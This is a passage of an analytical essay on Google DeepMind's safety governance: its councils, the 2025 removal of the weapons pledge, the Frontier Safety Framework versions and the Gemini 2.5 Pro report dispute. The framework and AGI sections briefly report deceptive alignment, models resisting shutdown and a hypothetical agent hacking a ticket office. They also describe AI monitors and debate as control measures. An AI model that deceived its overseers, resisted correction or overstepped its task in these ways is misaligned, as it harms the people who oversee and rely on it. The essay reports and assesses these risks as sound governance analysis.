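The page omits the councils' other members, how often they meet, and whether they vote. It gives no example of a decision and doesn't specify whether either council could stop a project. The wording suggests that neither could, because it describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as "advising and partnering with" the teams whose work the council evaluates against Google's AI Principles.

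Saved copies of the page from March and November 2026 have the same text, and parts of it were out of date by November. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026), an interview published by Fortune in August, gave Ibrahim's title as chief AI readiness officer. She may still chair the council, but the page is no longer good evidence that she does. The first item under "recent research" is the stronger security protocols of February 2025, which the laboratory had since revised twice.

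Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI work, describes a more powerful body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases". The *Responsibility & Safety* page doesn't mention this forum. King almost certainly knew about it, since Richardson and King (2026) introduced the report on The Keyword in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*.

The report also covers an AGI Futures Council, which is separate from Legg's AGI Safety Council. The Futures Council draws its members from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and makes recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. The forum is therefore the only one of these four bodies that Google describes as approving anything. In its description of the forum, Google does not identify the members, mention a case in which the forum refused a release, or say whether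 it has to follow the councils' advice.

### The pledge on weapons

In February 2025, Google changed its AI Principles, which the Responsibility and Safety Council uses as its standard. The 2018 version had a section on applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google replaced that section with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

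In *Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog The Keyword, James Manyika and Hassabis explained the change. They wrote that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 and pointed to global competition over AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. The national security argument explains why Google had to drop its refusal to build weapons, since a company that wants to help democratic governments with defence can't easily keep a general ban. The technology's progress justifies some revision, but it doesn't explain that change.

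Google published its annual responsibility report on the same day that it removed its anti-weapons pledge. Jikguard's *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge* (2025) suggested that the most notable thing about the report might be that it didn't mention weapons or surveillance.

The new text is also harder to hold Google to. Outsiders could check whether a contract broke the old pledge. Under the new wording, they would have to judge whether the oversight was "appropriate", which usually takes inside knowledge. Google kept the reference to international law, which rules out some weapons and surveillance, but far from all.

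The revision also changed the meaning of DeepMind's page, because the page only points to the AI Principles. Google could change the standard for the laboratory's reviews without editing the page. A reader who compared copies from before and after February 2025 might not see that Google had dropped the pledge.

It is unclear whether DeepMind's own refusal to work on weapons is still in force. In June 2023, two months after the merger, Ibrahim still cited the Operating Principles and their ban on autonomous weapons, according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). By May 2024 the laboratory wrote that Google's AI Principles were "at the heart of our work", so it had begun citing Google's rules well before Google weakened them. The 2022 post is still online with its four refusals, with no note on whether they still apply.

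### The Frontier Safety Framework

The blog's most specific promises are about severe risks from the most capable models. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described how the laboratory would handle them. Its researchers identify the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in a severe harm, such as a major cyberattack, and call this a Critical Capability Level. They test models often enough to get a warning before one reaches that level. When a model sets off the warning, the laboratory applies a plan to stop outsiders from stealing the model and users from misusing it. The framework's first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

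Dragan and colleagues committed the laboratory to regular testing and to having the framework fully in place by early 2025. They promised less about how it would respond to a bad test result. The response plan "should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks", so a warning doesn't oblige anyone to stop. They called the framework "exploratory" and believed no existing model posed these risks.

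The second version came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped the weapons pledge. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced "stronger security protocols on the path to AGI". Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that an international AI summit in Paris was a week away. Manyika and Hassabis wrote on The Keyword that the additions included advice on where protection against theft matters most, a procedure for preventing misuse, and a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. They also wrote that the laboratory now used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, so Google, by its own account, roughly met its deadline.

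*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the framework's third version on 22 September 2025. The new version added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also addressed models that might interfere with attempts to direct, modify or shut them down, which was the main focus of Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

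This post has the firmest commitment of the series. If a model reaches a relevant level, the laboratory will review a safety case, a detailed analysis meant to show that the risks are manageable, before releasing the model to the public. For models that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree, Flynn and colleagues extended the reviews to large-scale use inside the company. This closes a gap, because such a model could do damage long before any customer saw it. But Google both prepares and judges the safety case, and the post contains no promise to publish the result.

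On 17 April 2026 Google DeepMind added a section on version 3.1 to the same post. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks earlier. The post still has its original date at the top, with a note about the update below it.

A member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, assessed the revision in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer thought the new levels were a clear improvement and welcomed stricter security measures, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access, but found the level for stealthy models "notably vague" and the role of outside experts undefined. The reviewer also found the new governance section thin, because it mentions responsibilities and ways to escalate a problem but doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.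 The *Responsibility & Safety* page omits much the same information.

Changes to the framework are easier to track than changes to the AI Principles, because Google DeepMind's frontier safety page lists all four versions of the framework with their dates.

### The path to AGI

In April 2025, between the second and third versions, the laboratory published a long paper on AGI safety. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) summarised it on the blog in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. They wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years" and named four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. They explained only the first two. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and misalignment means that the AI pursues a goal its users didn't intend. For example, a system asked to book cinema tickets might hack into the ticket office to take seats that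 other people had already booked.

The researchers propose to counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities and protecting the model from theft. Misalignment is harder to address, because people may not be able to judge the work of a system more capable than they are. Even Go experts failed to see how good one of AlphaGo's moves was at the time. The researchers therefore want AI systems to help assess answers, for instance by debating each other. As a second line of defence, another AI would monitor the system's actions, rejecting unsafe ones and flagging any it was unsure about for review.

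The post by Dragan, Shah and their co-authors is a weak commitment. It describes what the laboratory is "exploring" and "aiming" to do, and sets no deadlines or conditions for a release. It also describes the AGI Safety Council as "making recommendations on safety measures", which supports the view that the council only advises. A weak commitment is reasonable in a research plan about systems that don't exist yet, but the post is not a policy like the framework.

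The post is also milder than the paper. Fortune (2025) reported that the 145-page paper gives existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as examples of severe harm. On the blog, the researchers wrote of "severe harms" but didn't mention extinction. This omission matters less because the paper doesn't explain how AGI might cause extinction and is mostly about reducing the danger, but few people who read a summary go on to read the full paper. Google's (2025) notice on The Keyword is even briefer, mentioning AGI's power to transform the world but no particular risk.

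### What the label covers

Google DeepMind put the AGI post and the framework posts under "Responsibility & Safety", as a reader would expect. It also uses the label for a 2026 post about house-building in the UK and for the 2021 announcement of Gopher. The label fits the Gopher post better, because that post also covered the ethical problems of language models.

The label is also missing from some relevant posts. A January 2022 post about how artificial agents learn to obey and enforce rules is under "Research", as are older posts on alignment. The post on the AlphaFold review, which describes the ethics committee, is under "Company".

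Some of the laboratory's safety writing never appeared on the main blog. In September 2018 its researchers started a separate safety blog on the publishing site Medium. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The small share of safety posts on the main blog is therefore a poor guide to how much safety research the laboratory does.

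### Maini's account

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the first post on the Medium blog, which divided technical safety into specifying what a system should do, keeping it robust, and ensuring that people can monitor and control it. Maini worked on DeepMind's communications and policy team from 2018 to 2022. In a later account of DeepMind's publicity rules, reported by The Decoder, he said that nobody "at any level of the organization" had permission to publicly discuss the possibility of human extinction.

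According to Maini, the team coached researchers to dismiss such fears as alarmism, compare them to films like *Terminator* and move on to the benefits of AI for healthcare or the climate. He said people inside DeepMind knew that alignment was unsolved and that "far too few people" were working on it. DeepMind later relaxed the rule for positively framed posts.

All of this happened before the merger, so it is evidence about DeepMind, not about how Google DeepMind runs its blog today. The Decoder reported no reply from the laboratory and did not identify the blog post on extinction risk that DeepMind then allowed. Maini's own 2018 post shows that DeepMind allowed detailed public writing about safety in those years, but this doesn't contradict him, because researchers can discuss technical safety at length without mentioning extinction.

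Vice reported an episode that fits his account. Marcus Hutter, a DeepMind researcher, had co-written a paper on how advanced AI could end humanity. A spokesperson told Vice that DeepMind "was not involved in this work", and the company declined to comment on whether it agreed with the conclusions. This is only weak support, because Hutter also had a university post and companies often decline to comment on research done elsewhere.

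No such rule can have applied to the laboratory's leaders soon after the merger, since Ibrahim and Hassabis both signed the public statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. In August 2026 Ibrahim told Royle that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". She also recommended apocalyptic science fiction films as cautionary tales, nearly the opposite of the advice Maini remembered.

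Amanda Carl Pratt, who runs Google DeepMind's corporate communications, said in Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025) that one priority was to help people understand what AGI is and "how we can do it responsibly". She was worried about hype in the industry.

Hunter-Torricke, a colleague from the same period, was less satisfied. He was a communications executive who had helped shape DeepMind's public messaging after the release of ChatGPT, and he announced in late 2025 that he had left. "I only told half the story," he told TIME. He was speaking about his whole career, which also included work for Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, so the remark doesn't show how much DeepMind in particular left out.

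On balance, Maini's account is credible for the years he worked there. The laboratory has since become much more open about the worst risks, though its openness is uneven. Ibrahim discussed extinction with a journalist, but the blog's main post on AGI did not use the word.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was criticised for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a report on its safety. On 17 April, Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Hassabis that the campaign group PauseAI had organised. They accused the laboratory of breaking international pledges on the safe development of AI, and warned that releasing a model without details of its safety tests set a dangerous precedent.

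Google responded in the spring that the March release was experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. After the letter, Google said that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

Both sides accept that the documentation came after the release, but they disagree about whether an experimental release should count. The critics have the better argument, because people outside Google could already use the model, and calling it experimental doesn't reduce the harm they might do with it. But a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. Google also didn't break a promise in the first framework post, since Dragan, King and Dafoe had committed the laboratory to testing its models, not to publishing the results by a particular date.

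Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. When it launched the model in November 2025, it published a report on how it had tested it against the framework's levels and why it considered the release safe. The UK AI Security Institute had early access, and Google obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. The criticism may have contributed to the change, although Google has not said so.
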